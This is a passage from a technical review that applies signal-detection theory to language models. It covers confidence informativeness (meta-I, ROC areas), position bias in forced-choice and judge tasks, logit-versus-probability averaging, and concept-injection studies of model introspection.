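Cacioli ran into this problem in a follow-up study, which added Google's Gemma-2 to the three earlier models and brought the total to 224,000 trials. The first version used the M-ratio on open-ended questions. Version 2 abandoned it and adopted meta-I (in full, meta-I₂ʳ), the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

meta-I = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

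H is the entropy, the uncertainty in bits about whether an answer is right, and I is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the model's confidence reduces that uncertainty. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, so H is 1 bit. If the more confident half of its answers is 75% correct and the other half is 25% correct, the remaining uncertainty is 0.81 bits and meta-I is 0.19. Meta-I can be computed without a first-order d′, but it does not compare the model with an ideal observer, so a low value may mean that the model uses its information poorly or that it has little of it.

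Versions 1 and 2 reported that more accurate models had less informative confidence. Version 3, which appeared by July 2026, withdrew this result. The program that graded the answers had a length-related bias, and after correcting it and checking the grading against 1,830 human judgments, Cacioli no longer found the link.

A biased scorer can create false differences between models. Suppose two models both have a true ROC area of 0.85, and the scorer wrongly rejects some right answers regardless of their confidence. If these make up 10% of the answers marked wrong for the first model and 30% for the second, the measured areas will be 0.815 and 0.745. If the rejected answers also tend to have low log-probabilities, the error can instead raise the measured area while lowering measured accuracy, because the scorer marks many low-confidence answers wrong. A scorer that did this more to some models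 than to others would produce an inverse relationship between accuracy and informative confidence even if none existed. It is unclear whether this happened here, but longer answers could easily differ in their average log-probability.

On the corrected labels, meta-I still varies by a factor of 1.98 across the four models. Its rank correlation with accuracy is −0.80 on TriviaQA and 0 on Natural Questions. Of the 24 possible orderings of four models, 4 give a correlation of −0.80 or lower, so the study can't establish or rule out a link between meta-I and accuracy.

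Meta-I also predicts how much accuracy a model gains by withholding its less confident answers. In version 2, which used the old labels, keeping only the more confident half of the answers raised Mistral's accuracy from 42.7% to 70.7% and Gemma-2's from 60.0% to 77.4%. The rank correlation between meta-I and this gain was 0.80 in that version and is 1.00 on the corrected labels. The agreement is reassuring but unsurprising, because both measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

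The difference between subject areas also remained, and became more consistent across models. Confidence is now least informative on science and technology for all four models, whereas in version 2 Gemma-2's weakest area was geography. For three of the four models, meta-I still stays nearly flat as temperature rises and accuracy falls. This is hard to reconcile with the March study, in which Mistral's ROC area rose from 0.664 to 0.713 between temperatures of 0.5 and 1.

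The two studies also give different results for the spread of the evidence. In March, the instruction-tuned models had z-ROC slopes of 0.57 and 0.63 on TriviaQA at a temperature of 1, and Cacioli suggested that instruction tuning made the evidence for right answers unusually variable. In the follow-up, the slopes range from 0.78 to 1.18. The variances are still unequal, but for at least one model the evidence for wrong answers now varies more.

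The sensitivity ranking of Mistral and the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B appears to have reversed. At a temperature of 1, the March study gave Mistral a d_a of 1.97 and Llama 1.39. On the corrected labels, the values are 1.12 and 1.35. The new labels don't explain the whole reversal, because Llama already had the larger ROC area in March, with 0.795 against 0.751 at a temperature of 1.5 and 0.809 against 0.764 at 2. Mistral's 1.97 was also already in doubt, partly because bins of equal width inflate d_a for this model. The follow-up found stronger separation even before any relabelling. For Mistral on TriviaQA, the accuracies in version 2 imply an area of at least 0.78, while the March study reported 0.713, so something other than the labels must differ between the two analyses.

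The March preprint does not correct for length. It acknowledges that the scorer failed to recognise many right answers, with a missed-match rate of 30.1%, but assumes that this lowered sensitivity equally in all conditions. The follow-up makes that assumption hard to defend. The rise in ROC area with temperature has a plausible explanation that does not depend on the scorer, but the differences between models need to be recalculated.

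### Stated confidence and the choice of scale

Commercial models often hide their token probabilities, so researchers ask the models to state their confidence, usually from 0 to 100. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) examined how six models use this scale when answering general-knowledge questions, school mathematics problems and questions built around common misconceptions. The three most frequent values made up 78% to 92% of each model's ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of exactly 100 for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those answers were right.

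This clustering makes the expected calibration error (ECE) sensitive to the choice of bins. For GPT-5.2 on the general-knowledge questions, the ECE was 0.082 with bins of equal width and 0.051 with bins that held equal numbers of answers. The clustering also limits how finely the ratings can rank the answers, though the areas under the ROC curve still ranged from 0.74 to 0.88.

Dai and Wang then changed the scale. With a range from 0 to 20, the M-ratio rose by 0.03 to 0.08 in all six models and in Llama-3-8B, which they added as a check. Scales that began at 60 lowered it, because the models kept their ratings near the top of the range instead of spreading them out again. The models still preferred round numbers when the limits were unusual. On a scale from 3 to 38, more than half of the ratings were multiples of five, and up to 21% were outside the permitted range.

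These M-ratios, which range from 0.62 to 0.92 on the standard scale, should be interpreted with caution. The measure d′ requires a two-alternative decision, which none of the three question sets offers. Dai and Wang compute d′ from the shares of right and wrong answers whose confidence exceeds one threshold, and meta-d′ the same way at a second threshold. Their M therefore compares two points on a single ROC curve. If the evidence were normal with equal variances, M would be 1 for any observer, however poor the confidence signal. With unequal variances, d′ changes with the criterion, so M can differ from 1 even if the observer loses no information. For example, if d′ were 2.0 at the first threshold and 1.6 at the second, M would be 0.8.

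The 0–20 scale produced higher meta-d′ values as well as a better ratio. For GPT-5.2, meta-d′ rose from 1.84 to 1.92. But meta-d′, like the ratio, depends on the threshold. The rating that both LLaMA-4 models in the study gave most often, 90 out of 100, falls exactly on one of the two thresholds and counts as low confidence. Comparing ROC areas would be a safer way to choose between the scales.

### Frontier models compared by ROC area

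In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) compared 33 models by second-order ROC area rather than the M-ratio. In March and April 2026, he asked each model up to 1,500 questions from MMLU, a collection of four-choice exam questions, and had it state its confidence from 0 to 100. The areas ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, whose ratings carried no information about its errors, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6.

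On average, confidence separated right from wrong answers best in applied and professional subjects such as law and medicine, with an area of 0.750, and worst in natural science (0.662) and formal reasoning (0.655). Together with the follow-up study's result for science and technology, this suggests that the weakness in scientific subjects is not specific to one measure of confidence, although the two studies sort their questions differently. Difficulty does not explain the order in any simple way, because the applied subjects had the lowest accuracy. The order holds only for the models as a group. When Cacioli split the questions randomly into halves and compared each model's six subject scores between them, the median correlation was 0.16. For the most accurate models, the area for a single subject may depend on a handful of wrong answers.

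A newer model can improve its ROC area by giving lower confidence to the errors it still makes or by no longer making the confident errors that had lowered the area. To separate these two effects, Cacioli took the questions that an older model had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70. Gemma 4 31B correctly answered 83% of the questions Gemma 3 27B had confidently missed, but its confidence on the remaining errors was only 2.7 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected only 35% of Opus 4.1's confident errors, but average confidence on the rest fell from 89 to 81. The area rose in both cases, from 0.565 to 0.771 for Gemma and from 0.708 to 0.798 for Opus.

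This study was also corrected. Version 1 described OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B as a model with wildly varying confidence and an area of 0.530, close to chance. The program that read the responses had entered 50 whenever it found no confidence rating, which happened for 980 of the model's 1,500 answers. On the 518 usable answers the area is 0.800, but these answers are not a random sample because ratings were missing more often in some subjects than in others.

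Even correctly recorded ratings may not reflect a general ability to recognise errors. In a separate test, twenty of the models chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer after giving it. The ROC areas from that test had a rank correlation of 0.00 with the areas from the stated ratings. Dai and Wang report an average area of 0.82 for a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. A Qwen model of the same size reached 0.62 in the comparison of 33 models, which used a similar 0–100 prompt but partly different questions.

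## Forced-choice tasks and the control of position bias

A forced choice between two stimuli removes the yes/no bias, because a general readiness to say "yes" favours neither stimulus. The observer also has to answer when neither option seems right, so even the hardest comparisons yield data.

But the observer may still favour one of the two places. Suppose the observer adds a constant b to the evidence for whichever stimulus comes first. Let H be the share of "first" answers when the first stimulus is correct, and F the share of "first" answers when the second is correct. Then

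H = Φ((b + d′)/√2)

F = Φ((b − d′)/√2)

and subtracting one from the other eliminates the bias:

d′ = [z(H) − z(F)] / √2

With d′ = 2 and b = 2, H is 0.998 and F is 0.50, so the observer gets 75% right, while an unbiased observer would get 92%. Estimating d′ from the percentage correct alone would give 0.95, less than half its true value. Correcting for the bias requires trials with the right answer in each position.

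### How large the bias is

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the four-choice exam questions of MMLU to eight models four times, with the correct answer always at A, then always at B, C and D. They report the gap in accuracy between the best and the worst position, in percentage points:

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five worked examples | Reasoning "step by step" first |
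|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

They conclude that larger models are less biased. The smallest model does stand out, but when the models answer directly, DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion parameters, has a wider gap than the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. Reasoning before answering reduces bias more clearly, at least in English. In other languages, some gaps stayed large even with reasoning, such as 20.8 points for GPT-5.2 in Chinese and 29.5 for Qwen3-32B in Arabic. DeepSeek-V3.2 was less biased in its thinking mode, where it writes a long chain of reasoning before answering.

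An accuracy gap measures bias only indirectly, because a preference for A changes an answer only if it outweighs the evidence for another option. A model with strong evidence on every question could favour A and still show no gap. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments and likewise found that the effects of presentation showed up in the choices only when the options were nearly equal in value.

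The bias is easier to see when models judge texts, since two texts are often about equally good. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of models as judges, showed each pair of texts in both orders. The judges picked whichever text came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second both times in 4.2%. They gave the same verdict in both orders in 64.8%. The preference for the first text was stronger in English, Norwegian and Spanish than in Hindi, Yoruba and French. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models, which score answers during the training of other models, and found position bias in all of them, with deviations of 2% to 28% across answer positions.

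Some models show almost no overall preference for either position. *PerSo* (2026) asked fifteen models to choose between two persuaders shown in random order, and twelve of them picked the first between 45% and 58% of the time. The other three, Gemma-27B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, picked the second 60% to 65.5% of the time. Order can still matter when the overall split is even, because a model that favours the first option on half the items and the second on the other half would also pick each position 50% of the time.

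Researchers also cannot measure a model's position bias once and subtract it from later results. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed 27 runs in which older models chose between two texts. The models picked the first text between 11% and 92% of the time, depending on the run, and in the median run, order decided 40% of the items. GPT-3.5 picked the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another run of the same task on the same day. The experimenter therefore has to estimate the bias from the same trials that provide the evidence.

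### A counterbalanced trial

One comparison in Cacioli's study of Weber's law is between "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". The experimenter writes a question that offers "three dozen" as option A and "twenty-eight" as option B, and puts it into the model's chat template, the set of markers that the model learned in training to separate the user's message from its own reply. The prompt ends with the marker that opens the reply, so the next token is the first token of the answer. The experimenter runs the model once and subtracts the logit of "B" from the logit of "A" to get D₁. The experimenter then swaps the two expressions, runs the model again, and calculates D₂ the same way.

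If e is the evidence for "three dozen" and b the preference for A, then

D₁ = b + e

D₂ = b − e

and therefore

e = (D₁ − D₂)/2

b = (D₁ + D₂)/2

Buchanan and Foster also treat position bias as a constant that the model adds to the logit difference, and remove it by showing every pair in both orders. As a separate check, they offer the same investment under both labels, so e is zero and the whole logit difference is bias. They convert this bias, b, into an index, 2/(1 + exp|b|), which is 1 for an unbiased model, 0.54 for a bias of 1 logit and 0.005 for a bias of 6. Their models did worst on this check and one other.

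The calculation assumes that the evidence is equally strong in both orders. This assumption may fail because a language model reads from left to right, so its hidden states for the second option can take the first into account, but not the reverse. Swapping the two expressions also doesn't separate the effect of the label from that of position, because A always comes first. To separate them, an experimenter can add versions in which B comes first, or remove the labels. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) removed the labels in a different task, in which models wrote multiple-choice questions. Without labels, the odds that a model put the correct answer first rose by 76%. A model that had put it first in 25% of its questions would then do so in 37%. Labels can therefore offset a preference for the first position as well as add a preference of their own.

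### When the logits and the written answer disagree

Reading the logits of "A" and "B" makes sense only if the model would start its answer with one of these letters. Suppose it gives "The" a probability of 0.997, "A" 0.002 and "B" 0.001. The logit difference of 0.69 looks like a mild preference for A, although the model would almost never begin with either letter, and its written answer might be B. Buchanan and Foster therefore also measure how much probability falls on the permitted labels, which in this example is 0.003.

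*Look at the Text* (2024) compared first-token scoring with scoring of written answers on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. The instruction-tuned Gemma-7b scored 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by written answer. Mistral-7B (version 0.2) scored almost the same by both methods, at 53.2% and 53.6%, though its answers to individual questions may still have differed. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token answers were more sensitive to prompt format and more biased toward particular options than written answers were. It predicted that the mismatch would matter most for sensitive questions, which a model may refuse to answer.

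Those models are old, but newer ones raise a similar difficulty. When the experimenter reads the logits directly after the question, a model that normally reasons at length before answering has not yet done so. Written reasoning greatly reduced position bias in most of the models that Li and colleagues tested, so these logits may show a bias that the final answers lack. Buchanan and Foster used only models without a thinking mode.

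A model scored on its written output can give invalid answers. In the Weber study, 49 of Mistral's 1,500 answers to the main task were neither A nor B, and Cacioli excluded them. Mistral scored 74.8% on the rest. Counting all 49 as wrong would give 72.4%, and counting them all as right would give 75.6%, so excluding them made little difference.

### Averaging probabilities can hide the evidence

Researchers who have presented a pair in both orders still need to combine the two results. Averaging the probabilities hides the evidence when the position bias is strong. In an invented example, the evidence for "three dozen" is 1 logit and the bias towards option A is 6 logits. When "three dozen" is option A, its logit is 1 + 6 = 7 higher than that of the alternative, and the model picks it with a probability of 0.999. When it is option B, its logit is 5 lower, and the probability is 0.007. The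 mean probability is 0.503, which looks like chance. Averaging the logit differences instead gives (7 − 5)/2 = 1, which recovers the evidence exactly and corresponds to a probability of 0.73.

The softmax formula causes the problem because it compresses large logit differences into probabilities close to 0 or 1. If the bias pushes both orders into these extremes, the evidence can hardly move either probability. The mean probability for three strengths of evidence is as follows:

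| Bias (logits) | Evidence 1 | Evidence 3 | Evidence 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

Combining the logits first gives the values in the top row regardless of the bias. *Linking forward-pass dynamics in Transformers and real-time human processing* (Hu, Lepori and Franke, 2025) averages log-probability differences over the two orders, which has the same effect.

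When a model's logits are hidden, researchers have to estimate the probabilities from repeated answers. At a bias of 6 and evidence of 1, a thousand answers in each order would contain about one B in the first order and seven in the second, too few for a good estimate. A higher temperature would help, because it divides both the bias and the evidence by the same factor. At a temperature of 4, the shares of B would be 15% and 22%, and the experimenter could multiply the estimated evidence by 4 to undo the division. However, the model would also produce more answers that are neither A nor B.

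The choice between averaging probabilities and averaging logits affects one of the results in Cacioli's study of categorical perception. Cacioli had the models sort the numbers from 4 to 20 into categories such as "one digit" and "two digits", and averaged the probabilities over both orders. Mistral had an extreme position bias and a flat curve at about 0.50, and he counted it among the models that cannot report the category. If its bias were 6 logits and its evidence for "two digits" rose from −2 for the lowest numbers to +2 for the highest, the averaged curve would rise only from 0.491 to 0.509. Averaging the logits for the same answers would give a curve from 0.12 to 0.88.

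So neither the flat curve nor the calculation shows whether Mistral has the distinction. Averaging hides the strength of the evidence but not its direction, because the mean is above 0.5 whenever the combined logits favour the option. A change of category should therefore still appear as a tiny crossing of 0.5. Cacioli found no crossing for Mistral under any of three wordings, but he looked for crossings by fitting an S-shaped curve, which could easily miss one in a range of two hundredths. The evidence could also rise with the number without changing sign, for instance if the model favoured the words "two digits" throughout, a preference that swapping the options doesn't remove. The logits from both orders would show which explanation is right.

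### Prompt formats and the conflicting scores for Mistral

The Weber study shows how much a score can depend on the format of the question. With the prompt Cacioli had preregistered, accuracy was 50%, with position bias. He then added A and B labels and the chat template, leaving the expressions and ratios unchanged. The instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B then scored 78.5% and Mistral 74.8%. He concludes that forced-choice experiments with such models need labelled options. But he made both changes at once, so the template alone may have raised the scores.

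The format may also explain why the base version of Llama-3-8B, which has no chat template, scored 50%. Hu and colleagues gave base models a choice without labels or a template. The prompt gave Springfield and Chicago as the possible capitals of Illinois and ended with a sentence that stopped just before the capital's name. They then compared the probabilities of the two names. In the later layers of the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, the correct capital became the more probable one. However, a model may assign "Chicago" a higher probability simply because it is the more common word, and presenting the cities in both orders does not correct for that.

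Mistral's reported scores for comparing plain digits, such as 47 and 83, contradict each other. In one table of the Weber study, Mistral scores 50.0% and Llama 99.9%, which Cacioli takes as a sign that Mistral's instruction tuning failed to connect its representation of numbers to its answers. Later in the same preprint, he reports that an experiment on the causal role of the hidden states failed because both models were already near the maximum score on digit comparisons, at 97.6% and 99.4%. In the study of categorical perception, the same version of Mistral scored at least 99.9%.

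A difference in scoring could explain part of this. With evidence of 1 and a bias of 6, the model writes "A" in both orders and gets half of the trials right. If the experimenter combines the logits from both orders before deciding which option the model favours, the same model is right every time. The Weber study scored single written answers, while the later one describes Mistral as having a strong preference for A "prior to counterbalancing". The 50.0% might also be left over from the registered prompt, which produced the same score. Cacioli argues against a formatting problem, since all the models received the same template and labels. But the same format can suit one model better than another, and he concedes that he cannot fully rule out an effect of the prompt.

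Whatever the cause, Mistral can probably compare numbers. Even in the Weber study, it scored 74.8% on expressions such as "three dozen" against "twenty-eight", and 86.3% when a short text mentioned the two quantities. Both tasks are harder than comparing 47 with 83. The score of 50.0% is therefore weak evidence that the model has the information but cannot use it to answer.

### The size of the logit difference as a stand-in for reaction time

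When accuracy is close to 100%, it no longer distinguishes easy comparisons from hard ones, so Cacioli relies on the size of the logit difference as a stand-in for reaction time. He assumes that numbers farther apart in the hidden states the model uses to decide will also produce logits that are farther apart. He considers this assumption confirmed by the distances he measured in the hidden states, but those distances alone can't confirm a link between distance and logits. In Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model, the hidden states show a wider step at 10 but the logit differences show no corresponding effect.

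The sizes of logit differences are also hard to compare between models. Qwen2.5-7B's averaged about 21 and Llama-3-8B's about 8, although both models were right at least 99.9% of the time. Even within one model, Buchanan and Foster found that adding a clearly worse third investment could change the difference between the original two. The order of preference stayed fairly stable while its strength varied. Sizes are therefore safest to compare within one model and one prompt format.

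Position bias also distorts this measure if the experimenter averages the absolute differences from the two orders. If b is the bias and e is the evidence, the average of |b + e| and |b − e| is always the larger of |b| and |e|. With a bias of 6, evidence of 1 and evidence of 5 both give an average of 6, so a hard comparison gets the same score as an easy one. The base version of Llama-3-8B showed the largest standardised effect at 10, although its choices followed position alone. If Cacioli averaged the absolute differences trial by trial, that effect reflects a change in the bias rather than in the evidence. The experimenter can avoid this problem by calculating e from both orders before taking its absolute value.

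Another approach tracks how the answer develops from layer to layer. Hu and colleagues took the hidden state after each layer and applied the calculation that normally turns the last one into logits, a technique called the logit lens. This gives a provisional answer at every layer. Two comparisons may both end with a logit difference of 4 in favor of the correct option, but in one this lead appears by layer 10, while in the other the wrong option is ahead until layer 25. To capture such differences, Hu and colleagues added up the lead over all layers and recorded the layer at which it grew fastest. They also measured how strongly each layer raised the correct answer relative to its competitor.

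They tested these measures on 42 countries and US states, most of which have a capital that is not their largest city. Forty-one people chose between the capital and the competing city by pressing a key, and three Llama-2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters did the sentence task described above. For the smallest model, the layer at which the lead grew fastest improved predictions of human accuracy over those from the final layer alone. The layer that most raised the correct answer improved predictions of reaction time. In a related task without options, the middle layers favoured the larger city and the later layers the capital, much as a person asked for the capital of Illinois might first think of Chicago and then correct it to Springfield.

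The roughly 1,700 responses are weaker statistical evidence than they appear, because each layer measure has only 42 values, one per country or state. The analysis accounts for differences between participants but not between places, so chance patterns can look significant. The logit lens also applies a calculation that the model learned for its last layer, so its results for early layers can be inaccurate.

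## Detecting signals planted in the hidden states

In a hearing test, an audiologist plays faint tones at irregular intervals and asks the patient to respond to each one. Researchers can run a similar test on a language model, with a vector in place of the tone. On some trials they add the vector to the model's hidden states, on others they leave the hidden states alone, and each time they ask the model whether it notices anything. If h is a hidden state at the chosen layer and v is the vector, the model continues its computation with

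h′ = h + α · v

The steering strength α corresponds to the loudness of the tone. Trials without an added vector are the noise trials, and a "yes" on one of them is a false alarm.

### Concept injection in Claude

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran the experiment that most later work builds on. The results first appeared in October 2025, along with Anthropic's shorter announcement, *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025).

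In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) made the vectors from the model's own hidden states. For the concept "dust", he gave the model the prompt "Tell me about dust", recorded the hidden state just before the reply, and subtracted the average hidden state for the same prompt with other words. He did this for 50 random words. In the test prompt, he told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. He added the vector starting just before the question and continuing until the end of the reply.

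Another Claude model graded the replies. A reply counted as a success if it was coherent, answered "yes", named the concept, and claimed to have detected it before naming it. The last condition is needed because steering makes a model talk about the concept, and a model that has just written "amphitheaters" for no reason could infer from its own text that something is wrong.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. Vector strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. With weaker vectors the model usually denied noticing anything, and with much stronger ones its output was dominated by the concept or garbled. When no vector was added, none of the publicly released models gave a false alarm in 100 trials, but some variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals gave many.

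A reply had to name the concept to count as a success but not to count as a false alarm, so the 20% is not quite a hit rate. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3%. With 20% hits and 3% false alarms, d′ would be 1.0, and a lower false-alarm rate would make it higher.

### From hits and false alarms to a psychometric function

Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, scored detection separately from naming, so their hits and false alarms follow the same rule. They injected 500 concepts into Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google. At a strength of 4, the instruction-tuned version claimed a detection on 66.1% of trials for the 242 concepts that it detected most often and on 8.8% for the other 258, which averages to 36.5%. Applying d′ = z(H) − z(F) to their results gives:

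| Version of Gemma3-27B | Strength | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | up to 4 | about 40% | 42.3% | −0.06 |
| Instruction-tuned | 2 | 10.8% | 0% (taken as 0.5%) | 1.34 |
| Instruction-tuned | 4 | 36.5% | 0% (taken as 0.5%) | 2.23 |
| Instruction-tuned, refusal direction removed | 2 | 63.8% | 7.3% | 1.81 |

A false-alarm rate of zero would make d′ infinite, so the d′ values in the table are based on an assumed rate of one false alarm in 200 trials. The 0.89 difference in d′ between the two strengths doesn't depend on this assumption, because the false-alarm rate cancels out.

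The psychometric function for this task gives the share of "yes" answers at each strength:

P(yes) = Φ(d′(α) − k)

where k is the criterion, here 2.58. If d′ keeps rising at the same rate, the curve passes 50% at a strength of about 4.8. Two measured points can't show whether it does, and very strong vectors make the replies incoherent.

A threshold read off this curve depends on the criterion as well as on sensitivity. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) makes the same distinction for a model's decisions about when to act, pairing the slope of the "yes" curve with d′ and its crossing point with the criterion. For example, when Macar and colleagues removed the hidden-state direction associated with refusing requests (last row of the table), the hit rate at a strength of 2 rose from 10.8% to 63.8%. If the slope stayed the same, the 50% point fell from 4.8 to about 1.2.

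This apparently large gain in sensitivity could be entirely a change of criterion. If the unmodified model also had a d′ of 1.81, its hit rate of 10.8% would imply about one false alarm in 850 trials, which an experimenter could easily record as 0%. Macar and colleagues conclude that much of the model's ability does not show up under ordinary prompts, and suggest that refusal training suppresses both correct and false reports, as a strict criterion would.

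### A "yes" bias that false alarms do not reveal

The main objection to these experiments is that steering might make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Comparing hits with false alarms does not remove this bias, because the formula for d′ assumes the same criterion on signal and noise trials, and the experimenter steers the model only on signal trials. Suppose a model has no information about the injection, and steering only lowers its criterion k from 2.5 to 0.84. The false-alarm rate would be 0.6%, the hit rate 20%, and the calculated d′ 1.66, although the true sensitivity is zero.

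To test whether steering makes a model more likely to say "yes" in general, researchers steer it while asking an unrelated question whose answer is "no". Lindsey did this with Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers.

The objection was right for a small open model. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) injected vectors into Llama-3.1-8B at eight layers and five strengths and measured the logit of "YES" minus that of "NO". Without injection the difference was −3.96, which they subtracted from every result. At the earliest layer, detection accuracy rose from 59.5% at a strength of 1 to 94.1% at 2 and 97.3% at 5, with chance at 50%. Accuracy thus follows a regular psychometric function of strength, with a 75% threshold at a strength of about 1.4.

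But the same vectors had nearly the same effect on control questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" At the earliest layer and a strength of 5, injection raised the logit difference by 3.19 for the detection question and 3.22 for the control questions. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two effects correlated at 0.999. The curve therefore measured how strongly steering promotes "yes". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) repeated the test on the same model, also with 40 combinations, and attributed the whole increase in the "yes" logit to a general shift toward affirmative answers. It notes that larger models may not have this problem.

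Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported a detection in up to 53.9% of its coherent replies and Llama in up to 31.7%. There were no false alarms in 30 trials with Qwen and 50 with Llama. Plain factual questions revealed little general "yes" bias, so Lederman and Mahowald tried questions closer to the detection prompt, asking whether a different model had received an injection. At many layers, the steered model answered "yes" as often as it did about itself. An earlier version of the paper interpreted this control differently.

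They then concentrated on layers where the model said "yes" more often about itself, but the bias remained. At layer 30 and a strength of 6, Qwen claimed in 29% of coherent replies to feel as though it had hands, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The detection question still got more "yes" answers than any of these control questions. So part of the hit rate in these models comes from a bias toward "yes", and control questions about facts alone would have missed most of that bias.

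Obvious factual questions leave little room for a response bias to show. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) added a steering vector to the hidden states of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while the model processed an earlier exchange, and removed it before asking about the injection, so the model could not be reacting to a vector that was still active. With a plain prompt, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% otherwise. With an added document on how models might access their earlier hidden states, the figures were 39.9% and 0.8%. This raises d′ from 0.13 to 2.15, so the document did more than make the model readier to say "yes" in general.

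On factual questions, the injection moved the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points, which Pearson-Vogel and colleagues take as evidence against a general bias. But the rise from 0.8% to 39.9% on the detection question is a shift of 4.4 logits, and the same shift would raise the probability of "yes" to a factual question from 0.001% to only 0.08%. A better comparison is with questions the model is unsure about, such as whether snakes have eyelids. On these, injection moved the probability by up to 25.8 points, and under several prompts by more than on the detection question. Comparing logits, as Hahami and colleagues did, would make the experiment more convincing.

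Macar and colleagues tested whether the vectors bias the model toward answering "yes". If a vector triggered a "yes" only because it pointed along a direction that promotes "yes", the opposite vector should promote "no". They took pairs of easily detected concepts, subtracted one vector from the other, and steered the model along the difference in both directions. For 23.3% of the pairs, the model claimed a detection in both directions. A single "yes" direction can't explain those pairs, though it may explain part of the detection rate.

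Researchers add random vectors to test whether any disturbance of the hidden states has the same effect as a concept vector. Lindsey had to scale them to the length of a concept vector at strength 8 before Opus 4.1 reported anything, and it then did so on 9 of 100 trials. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that random vectors of equal length had almost no effect in a Qwen model.

Ferrara (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* that a random vector of equal length may be too easy a control, because it usually disturbs the model's output less than a meaningful vector does. Ferrara therefore tried to match the vectors by their effect on the output, but got a close match for only one of eight models. The models had 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, and most of the interventions disrupted the hidden states without adding a concept. Over 11,216 pairs of trials from two of the models, where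 each pair had one trial with an intervention and one without, d′ was 0.004.

Of the two models, Qwen2.5-7B almost always answered "no" and Mistral-7B almost always answered "yes", so their answers carry little information about the intervention. The small positive d′ also depends on dropping unreadable answers, as Ferrara did. Counting them as "no" changed the pooled value to −0.12. This negative result applies to small models and unspecific disturbances, so it doesn't contradict the findings on concept vectors in much larger models.

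### Choosing the place or strength of the signal

Hahami and colleagues used two forced-choice tasks, which avoid the "yes" bias. In one, Llama-3.1-8B read two sentences, each injected with the same vector at a different strength, and had to say which injection was stronger. The experimenters counterbalanced the trials by swapping the strengths. For injections at layer 3, accuracy was 83% with strengths of 3 and 7 (d′ = 1.35). For injections at layer 15 or later, accuracy fell to chance.

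At layer 3, accuracy was lower for strengths 2 and 6 (73%) than for 3 and 7, although Weber's law would suggest the opposite because the ratio is larger for 2 and 6. The difference in strength is 4 in both cases, so the difference alone doesn't explain the result either. There are too few pairs to fit a more specific rule.

In a second task, the model had to pick which of ten sentences contained the injection. Accuracy reached 88% at layer 2 (chance was 10%), which corresponds to a d′ of about 2.9. Each of the ten sentences received the injection in turn, so a fixed preference for some positions could not produce this score.

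The model that had shown no sensitivity beyond a "yes" bias therefore had plenty of information about the injection. Its attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, may explain this. After an injection at layer 2 into one of five sentences, all 32 heads in layer 3 increased their attention most to that sentence. Late injections leave too few layers for the model to turn this information into an answer, and the layers between the injection and the answer also weaken the disturbance.

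However, the model might choose a steered sentence in answer to almost any question about the list. One could test this by steering one of the ten sentences and asking which is the longest. If the model again chose the steered sentence, its 88% result would reflect a bias toward conspicuous text, much as the yes/no results reflected a bias toward "yes". Hahami and colleagues do not report such a control.

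### Noticing a disturbance and knowing what it is

Lindsey counts a report as introspection only if it is accurate and depends causally on the state it describes. The state must also influence the report through the model's internal computation rather than through text the model has already written. Concept injection can test these three conditions because the experimenter sets the state and can change it. Lindsey also requires the model to represent the fact that it is in this state, which he says his experiments do not show directly.

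Naming the injected concept is weak evidence that a model has recognised anything about its own state, because injecting a vector for "bread" can simply make the word "bread" more likely. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had their model choose the injected concept from a list of nine, and its choices carried up to 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the right answer. It identified "programming" almost every time but never "cats" or "bread". They argue, correctly, that this rules out generic noise. Lederman and Mahowald object that the design does not separate recognition from the ordinary effect of steering on word probabilities.

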